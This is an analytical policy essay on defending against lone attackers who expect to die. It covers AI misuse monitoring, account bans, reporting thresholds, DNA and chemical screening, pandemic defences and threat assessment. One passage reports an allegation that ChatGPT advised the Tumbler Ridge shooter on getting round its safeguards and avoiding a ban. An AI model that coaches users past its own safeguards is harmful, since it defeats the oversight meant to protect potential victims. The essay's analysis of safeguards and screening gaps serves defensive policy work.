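A patient attacker can get past a model that rarely fails. If a model refuses 99 harmful requests in 100, and each attempt is independent, a person who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^300). However, those attempts also give the company about 300 chances to notice him. Refusals are therefore useful even when they eventually fail, because they make an attacker repeat requests that account monitoring may detect.

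The attacker succeeds if he gets the answers he needs before the company closes his account. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a usable answer and a 1 per cent chance of getting the account closed. If he needs one answer, he has an even chance of getting it in time. If he needs three, his chance falls to one in eight. His chances improve if he can open another account and keep what he has learned.

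| Accounts he can use | Chance of getting one answer | Chance of getting three answers | Chance of getting three if closure is three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 31% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 10% |

Suspending an account works best against projects that need a lot of help, such as a biological weapon, and worst against a simple attack that needs one missing fact. It also depends on keeping the person out afterwards. The most useful thing an identity check could do against someone indifferent to his own survival is let the company recognise him when he comes back. An account with another company would serve him just as well, so companies also have to tell one another whom they have banned.

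### What has monitoring caught?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases included cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance, propaganda, conventional weapons and biology. The users included suspected state agents, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals.

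The biological cases are the most relevant here. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports five, all involving working scientists. The scientists had got round Anthropic's block on users in certain countries and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned their accounts but wrote that it could not "assert that they intended harm".

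In one case from May 2026, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful to live animals. Such research can lead to vaccines, but Anthropic could tell that a military institute would carry out the experiments. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

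Monitoring grant applications can find suspicious work long before it produces anything, because scientists apply near the beginning of a project. They also have to describe their aim, methods and institution, which gives reviewers a lot of information. But a loner doesn't apply for grants. Klein said that nobody announces a wish to build a biological weapon and kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way", and a careful omnicidal actor presumably wouldn't either.

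Anthropic's cyber cases suggest that monitoring may be too slow for some attacks. One intruder used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In the same group of cases, criminals stole a customer's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the customer's identity would not have stopped them, because the customer was the victim of the theft. Three weeks is a very long time in a cyberattack but a short time in a biological project, so a delay that is too long for cyber defence may be tolerable for biological defence.

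Anthropic also warns that a cyberattack's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it, because AI lets an individual do work that once required a skilled team. An investigator who assumes that amateurs are harmless or that capable attackers work for states could badly misjudge a lone user.

Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which involved *distillation* (using a model's answers to train another model). This may be because those models have stronger safeguards or because their misusers are better at hiding. Anthropic's cases include only people it caught, with no estimate of how many it missed, so they cannot show which explanation is right. The cases are also not typical, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel ones.

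None of the cases reported from the biological section involves a despairing individual who wanted mass death. The closest case to a violent non-state group is a user in Yemen who tried to develop software for weapons. Volz identifies this user from the context as the Houthi militia. The Houthis govern territory and want to keep it, so they could have something to lose if exposed.

### When should a company call the police?

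On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and sibling at home, then an educator and five students. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

The company had found what it called misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the police. It decided not to because the account did not show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

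Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI found another account of hers after the police had published her name. So the company's monitoring identified a dangerous person well in time, but the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT and the company reported her to the police too late.

It is hard to say whether an earlier report from OpenAI would have saved anyone. *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*, in The Straits Times, reports that the police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have added little to what they knew. It would have been most useful to an officer deciding whether to return the guns or check on her again. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa,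 called the decision not to report "a missed opportunity", though she accepted that users' privacy makes such decisions difficult.

OpenAI's threshold required a risk to be both credible and imminent. Requiring credibility protects people who write crime novels or make tasteless jokes. The imminence requirement is harder to justify, because a company that waits until an attack is imminent gives up the months in which officers could have talked to the person, removed weapons or found a doctor. It would make sense if the police could do nothing except rush to a house. The rule would be even worse for a biological plot, which might take many months of work, because the attacker would already have made the weapon by the time the danger was imminent.

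A better test would let a company report a less certain danger when the possible harm is greater. It could not rely on what people say they want, because most people who write that humanity should die will never hurt anyone. Practical steps are better evidence, such as buying materials, returning to the same technical problem for weeks, or opening a new account after a ban.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of people who evade bans and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It also promised stronger procedures for cases that pose "an imminent and credible risk". OpenAI used almost exactly the same test in 2025 when it decided against a report, so this last promise will change little unless the company interprets the test more broadly.

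In September 2026, the American magazine Mother Jones published what it described as parts of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. It alleged that the chatbot had advised her on how to get round its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) adds that the journalist was still waiting for answers from OpenAI. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) mentions a further allegation, that the chatbot gave her tips on avoiding another ban. If that is true, ChatGPT helped her get round OpenAI's suspension. The company faces several lawsuits over the shooting, and a trial could test the claims.

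### A detector that is almost never wrong

The warning signs are easy to see after an attack because everyone knows whose account to look at, but before the attack the company has to find that account among all the others.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 100 are preparing a real attack. Suppose also that a detector flags 99 per cent of the attackers and only 0.01 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented, and are probably better than a real detector would achieve. The detector would flag 99 attackers and about 120,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,200 innocent people for each attacker.

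If there were only ten attackers, the detector would raise about 12,000 false alarms for each one it caught, more because attackers are so rare than because of any fault in the detector. The preventive policing that Bostrom imagines would have the same problem.

Companies can reduce false alarms by reviewing flagged accounts in stages. Suppose a slower automated check looks at each flagged user's whole history, keeps 90 per cent of the attackers and clears 99 per cent of the innocent users. Human investigators then study the remaining cases, keeping 90 per cent of the remaining attackers and clearing 95 per cent of the remaining innocent users.

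| After this stage | Attackers still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 99 | 120,000 | About 1,200 |
| Check of the whole history | 89 | 1,200 | About 13 |
| Human investigators | 80 | 60 | Fewer than 1 |

More than half of the people on the final list are attackers, which might justify a call to the police. But the extra stages have raised the number of missed attackers from one to 20 out of 100. The calculation is also valid only if each stage uses new evidence. A thriller writer whose questions triggered the detector may also look suspicious to a reviewer who reads only those questions.

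The workload depends on how often the detector flags accounts. If employees spent ten minutes reading each of the 120,000 flagged accounts, the work would take 20,000 hours, which about 11 full-time employees could do in a year. If the detector flagged 120,000 new accounts every week, the company would need about 500 full-time employees.

Anthropic already combines automated safeguards with human investigators. In a separate study of cyber misuse, it counted 832 accounts banned this way between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. This suggests that a staged process can leave a manageable number of cases, although the count doesn't measure how many attackers got through or how many banned users were harmless.

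Another remedy is to search a smaller group. Suppose 20 of the 100 attackers are among a million users who ask advanced questions about viruses. With the original error rates, the detector would flag about 20 attackers and 100 innocent people, only five for each attacker. It would not check the other 80 attackers, who may be planning to use guns or vehicles.

This example is too optimistic, because legitimate virologists resemble a biological attacker far more than the average user does. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, or about 500 for each attacker. Narrowing the search therefore helps most when the company also has information that separates the legitimate users from the rest, such as where they work. Trusted access can supply that information.

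The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the company does next. A harmless user whose question is passed to a weaker model gets a worse answer, while sending armed police to his house could traumatise his family. So a company can act on weak suspicion if the response is mild and reversible, and report to the police only those cases that still look suspicious after every stage of checking.

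A legal duty to report could upset this balance. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the GAO investigation, has called for companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. Such a duty would prevent a company from staying silent to protect its reputation. But if the law punished companies for missing attackers and not for raising false alarms, a cautious company might send all 120,000 names to the police, who would have to sort them with less information than the company had. A workable law would probably have to specify how much review a company must do before it reports a user.

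### Who bears the cost?

A company has to keep people's conversations to look for patterns in them. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for queries to Fable so that it can detect misuse. The stored conversations can include discussions of illnesses, marriages and debts, and most of the people who have them will never have anything to do with weapons.

OpenAI's stated reasons for limiting reports to the police included privacy and the distress that an unannounced visit can cause young people and their families. The human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo fears a broader change, in which AI companies become "deputised as a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Vaillancourt replies that such powerful technology ought to come with some way to reduce credible threats, even if users worry about being spied on.

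Companies can partly meet the objection through the design of their monitoring. In a staged system, software screens out nearly all conversations and people read only the ones it flags. A company can delete the rest after a fixed period and monitor sensitive subjects more closely than ordinary ones. A government could still demand the stored conversations for another purpose. Anthropic's own investigation found users building systems to identify and monitor dissidents, and a duty to report "threats" to the authorities would be frightening in a country whose authorities were doing the same.

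Monitoring can also drive away the people it is meant to find. A man thinking of killing himself and others may tell a chatbot what he would not tell a doctor. If he expects it to alert the police, he may say nothing, and the company will lose both the warning and the chance to direct him to help. Nobody yet knows how often this happens, but it is a reason for companies to offer such users support as well as refuse to assist with an attack.

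Safeguards against such users also hinder researchers. Anthropic's newer models restrict a wide range of biology questions that could help with either a weapon or a vaccine, and the company banned the five groups of scientists without knowing whether they had done anything wrong. Anthropic argues that missing a real attempt could have severe consequences. This is persuasive for the most dangerous work, but less so as the restrictions spread to ordinary questions, because any one user is very unlikely to be an attacker and the restrictions are certain to delay useful research.

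Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, wants companies to give tools with this level of biological ability only to trusted researchers. Scientists with recognised employers would then avoid most of the refusals. Students, independent researchers and scientists in countries with few well-known laboratories would find it harder to qualify, unless the scheme gave them another way to do so. Weber mainly wants to exclude weapons researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. A scheme would have to check more than a user's apparent location to exclude them, since the scientists in Anthropic's cases had already got round its regional block.

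In an earlier publication on generative AI, GAO observed that developers have more incentive to improve performance than to protect against malicious use. A company that asks for identification and refuses more questions may lose customers to one that does neither, and an attacker can also switch to the less strict company.

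## What protection remains if the attacker has capable AI?

An attacker who finds a lax AI company, or runs an open-weight model on his own computer, may get every answer he asks for. He still faces obstacles that don't depend on who controls the model. He has to buy materials to turn those answers into a weapon, and the people around him may notice that something is wrong while he prepares. The weapon also has to get past whatever protects its victims.

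### Who may buy DNA?

DNA is the most revealing purchase for someone making a biological weapon. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks explains that laboratories use the same cells and enzymes for medicine and industry, so an inspector could learn little from most items on an invoice, but a DNA sequence is specific to a particular kind of virus. Many laboratories now order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, so those companies can ask what it is for.

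Screening covers both the order and the customer. The supplier compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a match is called a *sequence of concern*. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes growing agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, and that anyone who orders a sequence of concern should also have to show a legitimate use for it.

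Suppose a man orders part of a dangerous virus to his flat. He may not mind giving his real name, because he expects to be dead before anyone could use it to find him. The second check would still stop him if he couldn't show that he worked somewhere with a reason to study the virus. Like trusted access to an AI model, this check works against someone who has a clean record and no fear of prison, but it is weak against an insider.

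For decades most of this screening was voluntary. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the purchase properly, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to screen orders, but no company had to join. Export laws in more than 50 countries require some screening, but according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, regulators in most places penalise a supplier only for exporting dangerous sequences without a licence.

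Cost is one reason companies skip customer checks. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order. This is very little compared with the harm a check might prevent, but a company that skips checks can still undercut one that doesn't.

The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026, as described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, using a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep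 records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified service has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. That threat would not deter a scientist who planned to die, but the people who run his university would still want to protect it, so they have a reason to watch what he orders.

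The policy does not cover people who spend their own money, so a lone attacker would escape screening unless his supplier chooses to screen everyone. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), reports the views of several American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers, and thinks some of its wording is still too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover older benchtop machines and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

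Congress could close part of the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules requiring gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In a June open letter, signatories including the heads of the largest AI companies ask for the same requirement and want it extended to synthesis equipment (Foundation for American Innovation, *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*). These executives may be sincere, but such a law would mainly burden another industry.

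### How many suppliers have to screen?

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single lax supplier can defeat screening for everyone. But *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a plan from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that screening by roughly 80 per cent of suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk, provided buyers can't tell which suppliers screen.

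Both can be right, because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders, and 90 per cent of those recognise a dangerous one. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 28 per cent chance of getting his order through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If a refusal brings the police, he may get only one attempt. A buyer who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen can order from it.

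The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has adopted similar figures as targets for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list coverage above 80 per cent, a 90 per cent success rate in realistic tests, and enough secrecy to keep a bad actor guessing. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. Secrecy looks like the hardest of these aims to maintain, since suppliers compete for customers and would normally advertise an easy ordering process.

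When a supplier detects and refuses a suspicious order, the refusal obstructs an attacker who expects to die as much as one who doesn't. Reporting the order to the government can do more, provided someone reads the report quickly, because only a government can find out who placed the order and what else they have bought.

AI may also weaken the first check. The head of a synthetic DNA company argues in The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* that databases of known threats become less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* agrees that fixed lists are not enough, although it judges that the most advanced systems are still well short of designing new organisms easily. The customer check holds up better, because redesigning a sequence doesn't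 get an attacker a laboratory job.

### The chemicals for bombs

A lone attacker is much more likely to want a bomb than a virus, and governments have longer experience of controlling bomb ingredients. Since February 2021 the European Union has barred members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, although member states can license some purchases. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The United States is more permissive. Congress ordered controls on sales of one common fertiliser in 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but never brought them into force. A separate programme that required security measures at high-risk chemical sites lapsed in July 2023.

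Two plots show how such controls can work whether or not the attackers are afraid to die. In 2004 staff at a London storage company told police about a customer who was keeping a large amount of fertiliser there. Officers secretly replaced it with a harmless substance and later arrested the group. In 2011 an American chemical supplier reported a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who was planning a bombing alone, and the FBI arrested him within weeks.

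Anders Breivik's attacks in Norway are a discouraging case for controls on chemicals. He registered a farming business, which gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser. Months before the attacks, Norwegian customs gave his name to the security service because of a small purchase from a foreign chemical seller, but the service didn't follow it up in time. In July 2011 his bomb killed eight people in Oslo, and he then killed 69 more in a shooting on the island of Utøya. Even a perfect control on chemicals would have prevented only the bombing.

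Nobody has a good estimate of how many attacks these rules prevent. When the US National Academies reviewed possible controls in 2018, it could only compare them qualitatively. Jihadists in Europe turned increasingly to knives and vehicles during the 2010s, which may mean bombs had become harder to make. But the Islamic State was also telling its followers to use whatever they had, and an attacker killed 86 people with a lorry in Nice in 2016.

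DNA screening should be able to identify dangerous buyers more precisely than checks on purchases of bomb-making chemicals. Millions of farmers and householders buy those chemicals for ordinary uses, and a fertiliser purchase doesn't show what the buyer intends. Most customers for synthetic DNA work in laboratories, and the order itself shows what they want to make. But police have many bomb plots to learn from and almost no biological ones.

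### If the attack gets through

RAND published a strategy in August 2026 for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks at least ten times as bad as COVID-19, which has caused about seven million confirmed deaths. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, says in an interview with RAND (2026) that it combines nine measures because no single one is "bulletproof". According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, keep materials from attackers, detect misuse and deter attempts. Guerra also says AI could help someone get round the controls on materials, so the measures are not fully independent.

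The strategy treats preparation for pandemics as a form of deterrence, since an attacker who expects doctors to contain an outbreak has less reason to start one. Like other forms of deterrence by denial, this works only if the attacker knows about the defences and cares whether the attack succeeds. But a vaccine still protects people from the disease even if it fails to deter the attacker.

The researcher in War on the Rocks argues that defence should rest mainly on the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. The AI tools that matter most for designing viruses are specialised programs built with a fraction of the resources behind the leading chatbots, so slowing chatbot development would not hold them back. These tools are still limited in what they can produce. When a team at Stanford used one to design viruses that infect bacteria, only about 5 per cent of the designs worked, and all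 of those were at least 92 per cent identical to an existing virus. Trained people also had to do a good deal of the work by hand.

On this view, a designed virus would probably resemble one already in the textbooks, and a country that could handle the textbook version would have a head start. That seems right, but the head start could be only partial, because a close relative can still get past existing defences. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was more than 99 per cent identical to the original, yet it infected huge numbers of vaccinated people. The vaccines still prevented many deaths.

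Another article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that adversaries can now design threats to escape surveillance built for natural diseases and to defeat stockpiled treatments. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues that also found that biology favours the attacker. The Stanford results suggest that designers cannot yet reliably produce the threats the article describes, but the share of designs that work is rising quickly. For the related task of designing proteins that bind to a target, it rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025.

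Some defences work even if nobody recognises the disease. Well-fitting respirators, and better ventilation and filters in offices, schools and trains, reduce exposure to any airborne pathogen. An epidemic grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each of three measures cuts transmission by 40 per cent. The table starts with 100 infected people and ignores immunity.

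| Measures in place | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| One | 1.8 | 36,000 |
| Two | 1.08 | 220 |
| Three | 0.65 | 1 |

In this example, the three measures together would stop the epidemic, but none would do so alone. They have to be in place early, and they help less against a disease that spreads by touch, food or insects.

Early detection makes every other measure more effective. If cases double every four days, noticing an outbreak 12 days sooner means facing an eighth as many. Ordinary tests detect only particular diseases, so they can miss a new one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for anything becoming more common, although a rare infection is hard to find that way.

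Vaccines take longer. Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, nearly 11 months after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days. Vaccines for known viruses can be stockpiled before an attack, and the United States already stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population.

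CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that the technologies for a robust defence are largely available but that nobody has yet joined them into one system. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI to speed up disease surveillance, diagnosis and the development of treatments. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness, which would be useful even without an attack because they would also help in a natural pandemic.

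The workshop also treated *attribution*, or working out who carried out an attack, as central. Attribution makes retaliation possible when the attacker is a state or a group with sponsors, but when he is a loner who has already died, it mainly helps investigators find accomplices and any material he left behind.

For cyberattacks, the equivalent of clean air is a network on which one intrusion can't reach everything. Engineers repair, or *patch*, known flaws and divide the network into segments, so that someone who breaks into a power company's email can't operate its switches. They can also keep manual controls. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. The attackers were skilled, and Western governments later linked them to Russian military intelligence. The quick recovery is therefore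 some evidence that manual controls would also help against an amateur with very capable AI.

Biotechnology companies need similar protection, because a thief could steal dangerous data without ordering anything. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes two bills from September 2026 that would extend the federal protections for critical infrastructure to the industry and its genetic data.

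| Measure | Does the attacker have to fear the consequences? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an order for DNA or chemicals | No | Sellers who don't check |
| Reporting the order to police | No, if they act before the attack | Slow follow-up |
| Attribution | Yes, or a sponsor must | A dead loner with no sponsor |
| Vaccines and treatments | No | Time, if the disease is unfamiliar |
| Respirators and cleaner air | No | Needs to be in place beforehand |
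| Segmented networks and manual controls | No | Old systems and untrained staff |

### Reaching the person

Many attackers were in visible trouble before they became dangerous, but the measures discussed so far take the danger as given. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a lone white man in his mid-30s without particular expertise or resources. The best research on attackers who expect to die is about men like him.

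The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley compiled the life histories of people who had carried out public mass shootings in the United States since 1966. More than 80 per cent had been in a noticeable crisis beforehand. About 30 per cent had been suicidal before the shooting, and another 39 per cent were suicidal during it. Among those who attacked their own schools, 92 per cent were suicidal before or during the shooting. Many of these people seem to have attacked partly because they wanted to die.

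In a 2021 study of 170 of these attackers, Peterson, Densley and colleagues found that nearly half had also revealed their plans, and that those who did were more likely to have been suicidal or to have had counselling. The researchers suggest that disclosure may be a cry for help. An FBI study of 63 active shooters, published in 2018, found that 56 per cent had disclosed an intention to do harm and 48 per cent had been suicidal at some point. People around the shooters had noticed worrying behaviour in every case, but somebody had told the police in only 41 per cent.

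So although an attacker's wish to die makes threats useless, it can also make him easier to notice and sometimes easier to help. But researchers collected these figures after the shootings, and anyone who searches a killer's last year for a crisis will probably find one. Neither study had a comparison group of similar people who never attacked. More than ten million American adults seriously consider suicide each year, and only a handful of people carry out public mass shootings. Even if all of those attackers were suicidal, they would be about one in a million suicidal people.

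*Threat assessment* tries to address this problem by starting from a specific worry, such as a threat or a troubling remark. A school or workplace forms a team, usually with a manager, a mental health professional and a police officer, to find out whether the person has a grievance, a plan and the means to carry it out. Most threats turn out to be anger or a bad joke. In the few serious cases, the team may arrange treatment, warn possible victims, have weapons removed and stay in touch for months.

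The best experiment tested what schools do after a student makes a threat. In a trial reported in 2012, Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 American schools to use threat assessment teams or to wait. Students who made threats at the schools with teams were more likely to get counselling and less likely to get a long suspension. This is useful because a long suspension can deepen a desperate teenager's grievance and leave nobody watching him. But school attacks are so rare that no trial of this size could show whether the teams prevented any.

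Other evidence comes from plots that failed. A 2021 US Secret Service study of 67 averted plots against schools found that classmates and friends had often raised the alarm. Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 cases in California in which courts had ordered the removal of guns from people who seemed to be planning a mass shooting. None of the threatened shootings had taken place when the researchers checked. We can't tell how many would have happened without the orders, and the number may be small.

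Suicide prevention has stronger evidence, though for a different outcome. Barbara Stanley and colleagues studied 1,640 suicidal patients at hospitals for American veterans. Some worked with a clinician to write a short plan for coping with a crisis, then received follow-up calls. Over the next six months, 3 per cent of these patients attempted suicide or came close to it, compared with 5.3 per cent of those given the usual care. The researchers compared hospitals rather than assigning patients at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

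A suicidal wish also often passes. Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971, and about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. This supports the earlier argument for delaying an attacker, as a refused chemical order or a confiscated gun can do.

No study has shown that suicide prevention reduces mass attacks. But clinics don't have to identify the rare patient who might carry out an attack, because treatment helps the other patients too. The United States loses nearly 50,000 people to suicide each year, so prevention programmes would be worth funding even if they never stopped a mass attack. They would do harm if hospitals began to treat suicidal people as suspects, because frightened patients would stay away.

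### Believers and organised groups

All of this is much less certain for people with an ideology. Paul Gill and colleagues studied 119 lone terrorists in 2014 and found that 64 per cent had told family or friends of their intention. About a third had a history of mental illness. These attackers resemble mass shooters in some ways, and threat-assessment teams now handle both, but there is little good evidence on how well the teams do with ideological cases.

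The research on organised suicide attackers is thinner still. The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari and colleagues examined 15 Palestinians who had set out to commit suicide bombings and failed. They judged that six had suicidal tendencies, while none of the 14 organisers they examined did. If that pattern is general, organisations may choose people who are already vulnerable, and a family or doctor could sometimes reach the recruit first. But the sample was small and came from one conflict, and the men were in prison when they were examined. Other scholars maintain that most suicide bombers are psychologically normal. A group can also watch its recruit and keep him away from anyone who might change his mind.

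Nobody has studied enough omnicidal people to say whether they go through similar crises. Guy Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, seems to have felt despair like that of the attackers in the shooting studies. If the FBI's allegations are true, his friend Daniel Park also knew about his experiments with explosives. But Park shared his beliefs, and telling a friend helps prevent an attack only if the friend objects to it.

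Other attackers might look quite different from Bartkus. A person could conclude calmly, over many years, that humanity ought to end, while holding down a job and showing no sign of a crisis. A counsellor would have nothing obvious to treat, and a threat-assessment team would hear of him only if he told somebody or tried to buy something that a seller reported.

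## What can governments do, alone and together?

Governments can require sellers to report worrying orders. Many sellers have no legal duty to report anything, even though a seller may be the only person able to expose a calm attacker who acts alone. For two decades, international law has required governments to keep dangerous materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such people.

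### The law on older weapons

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every member state, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Several governments objected at the time that 15 countries were legislating for all the others.

Under the resolution, no state may support a non-state actor that seeks these weapons. Every state must pass and enforce laws against non-state actors who make, acquire, move or use them, and against anyone who helps or pays for such work. States must also track and guard related materials, and control borders and exports. These last duties matter most against an attacker who expects to die, because prison sentences do little to deter him.

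States report their measures to a committee of the Security Council, which records each country's laws and controls in a table called the national matrix. Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the Council, counts 185 states that have filed a first report and 157 that have named a contact person. According to the United Nations, the number of states that had filed a first report was already 185 in 2024, when the committee wrote to the eight that had not. In a later briefing published by the United Nations, the committee's chair said that only 39 states, about one in five, had submitted a voluntary plan for improving their controls.

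These numbers measure paperwork, and a country can file a report while leaving a laboratory unguarded. The committee has no power to inspect laboratories or fine governments.

The resolution does not mention AI and covers only part of the problem. It does not cover cyberattacks unless they aid an effort involving one of the listed weapons. A company that does not know its chatbot is helping an attacker is not an accomplice in the usual legal sense. "Related materials" can include technology, but only if certain treaties and arrangements or a national control list already cover it. A government could add model weights to its list, as the United States did in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models. The US rule exempted open models, and the government dropped it in May before companies had to comply.

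The United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)* reports that one speaker at an August 2025 Council meeting raised AI and the need to prevent misuse by non-state actors without blocking peaceful uses. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reports that the committee has begun updating the national matrices for a full review of the resolution in 2027. The committee could use that review to ask each state whether it requires DNA screening and whether its AI developers protect their model weights. This would not require a new treaty, although a state could leave the answers blank.

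The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons and requires each of its roughly 190 members to prevent anyone on its territory from making them. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the convention.

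Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, points out in *AI risks from non-state actors* that laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make other arms control easier. Even a good inspection system would probably miss a loner, because inspectors visit places that a government has declared or that another government suspects. Inspections could still help indirectly, because state programmes hold samples and employ specialists. If the FBI was right, the anthrax letters came from a government laboratory.

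The *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, in force since 2007, makes it a crime to possess radioactive material or a nuclear device with intent to kill, so police can arrest someone who is still preparing an attack. Its roughly 120 member countries must prosecute suspects or extradite them to a country that will, which denies organisers and suppliers a safe haven. A separate convention on protecting nuclear material, which countries strengthened in 2016, is more useful against a bomber who intends to die in the explosion, because it requires guards and locks.

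### Why might rivals cooperate?

No government gains from an attacker whom nobody can deter. Such an attacker might strike any country, and would not follow instructions reliably enough for a government to use. This argument is strongest for contagious diseases, which cross borders whatever their maker intended.

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and American and Chinese participants make this case in the same collection. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, notes that the two countries develop most of the world's leading models and hold most of its computing power, so an agreement between them would cover a great deal. Zheng Lefeng argues that cooperation is easier here than in military or economic affairs because neither side would have to limit its own AI development, only keep the most dangerous abilities from third parties.

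The last point is too optimistic, because keeping a capability from third parties can mean giving up a product. Suppose a country that publishes a dangerous open model gains 10 units in markets and influence, all at its rival's expense. If one or both countries publish, the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt both rises by one percentage point. The table shows each country's expected gain or loss, using invented figures.

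| Cost of the catastrophe to each country | Neither publishes | Only the first publishes | Both publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 each | First +2, second −18 | −8 each |
| 1,200 | 0 each | First −2, second −22 | −12 each |

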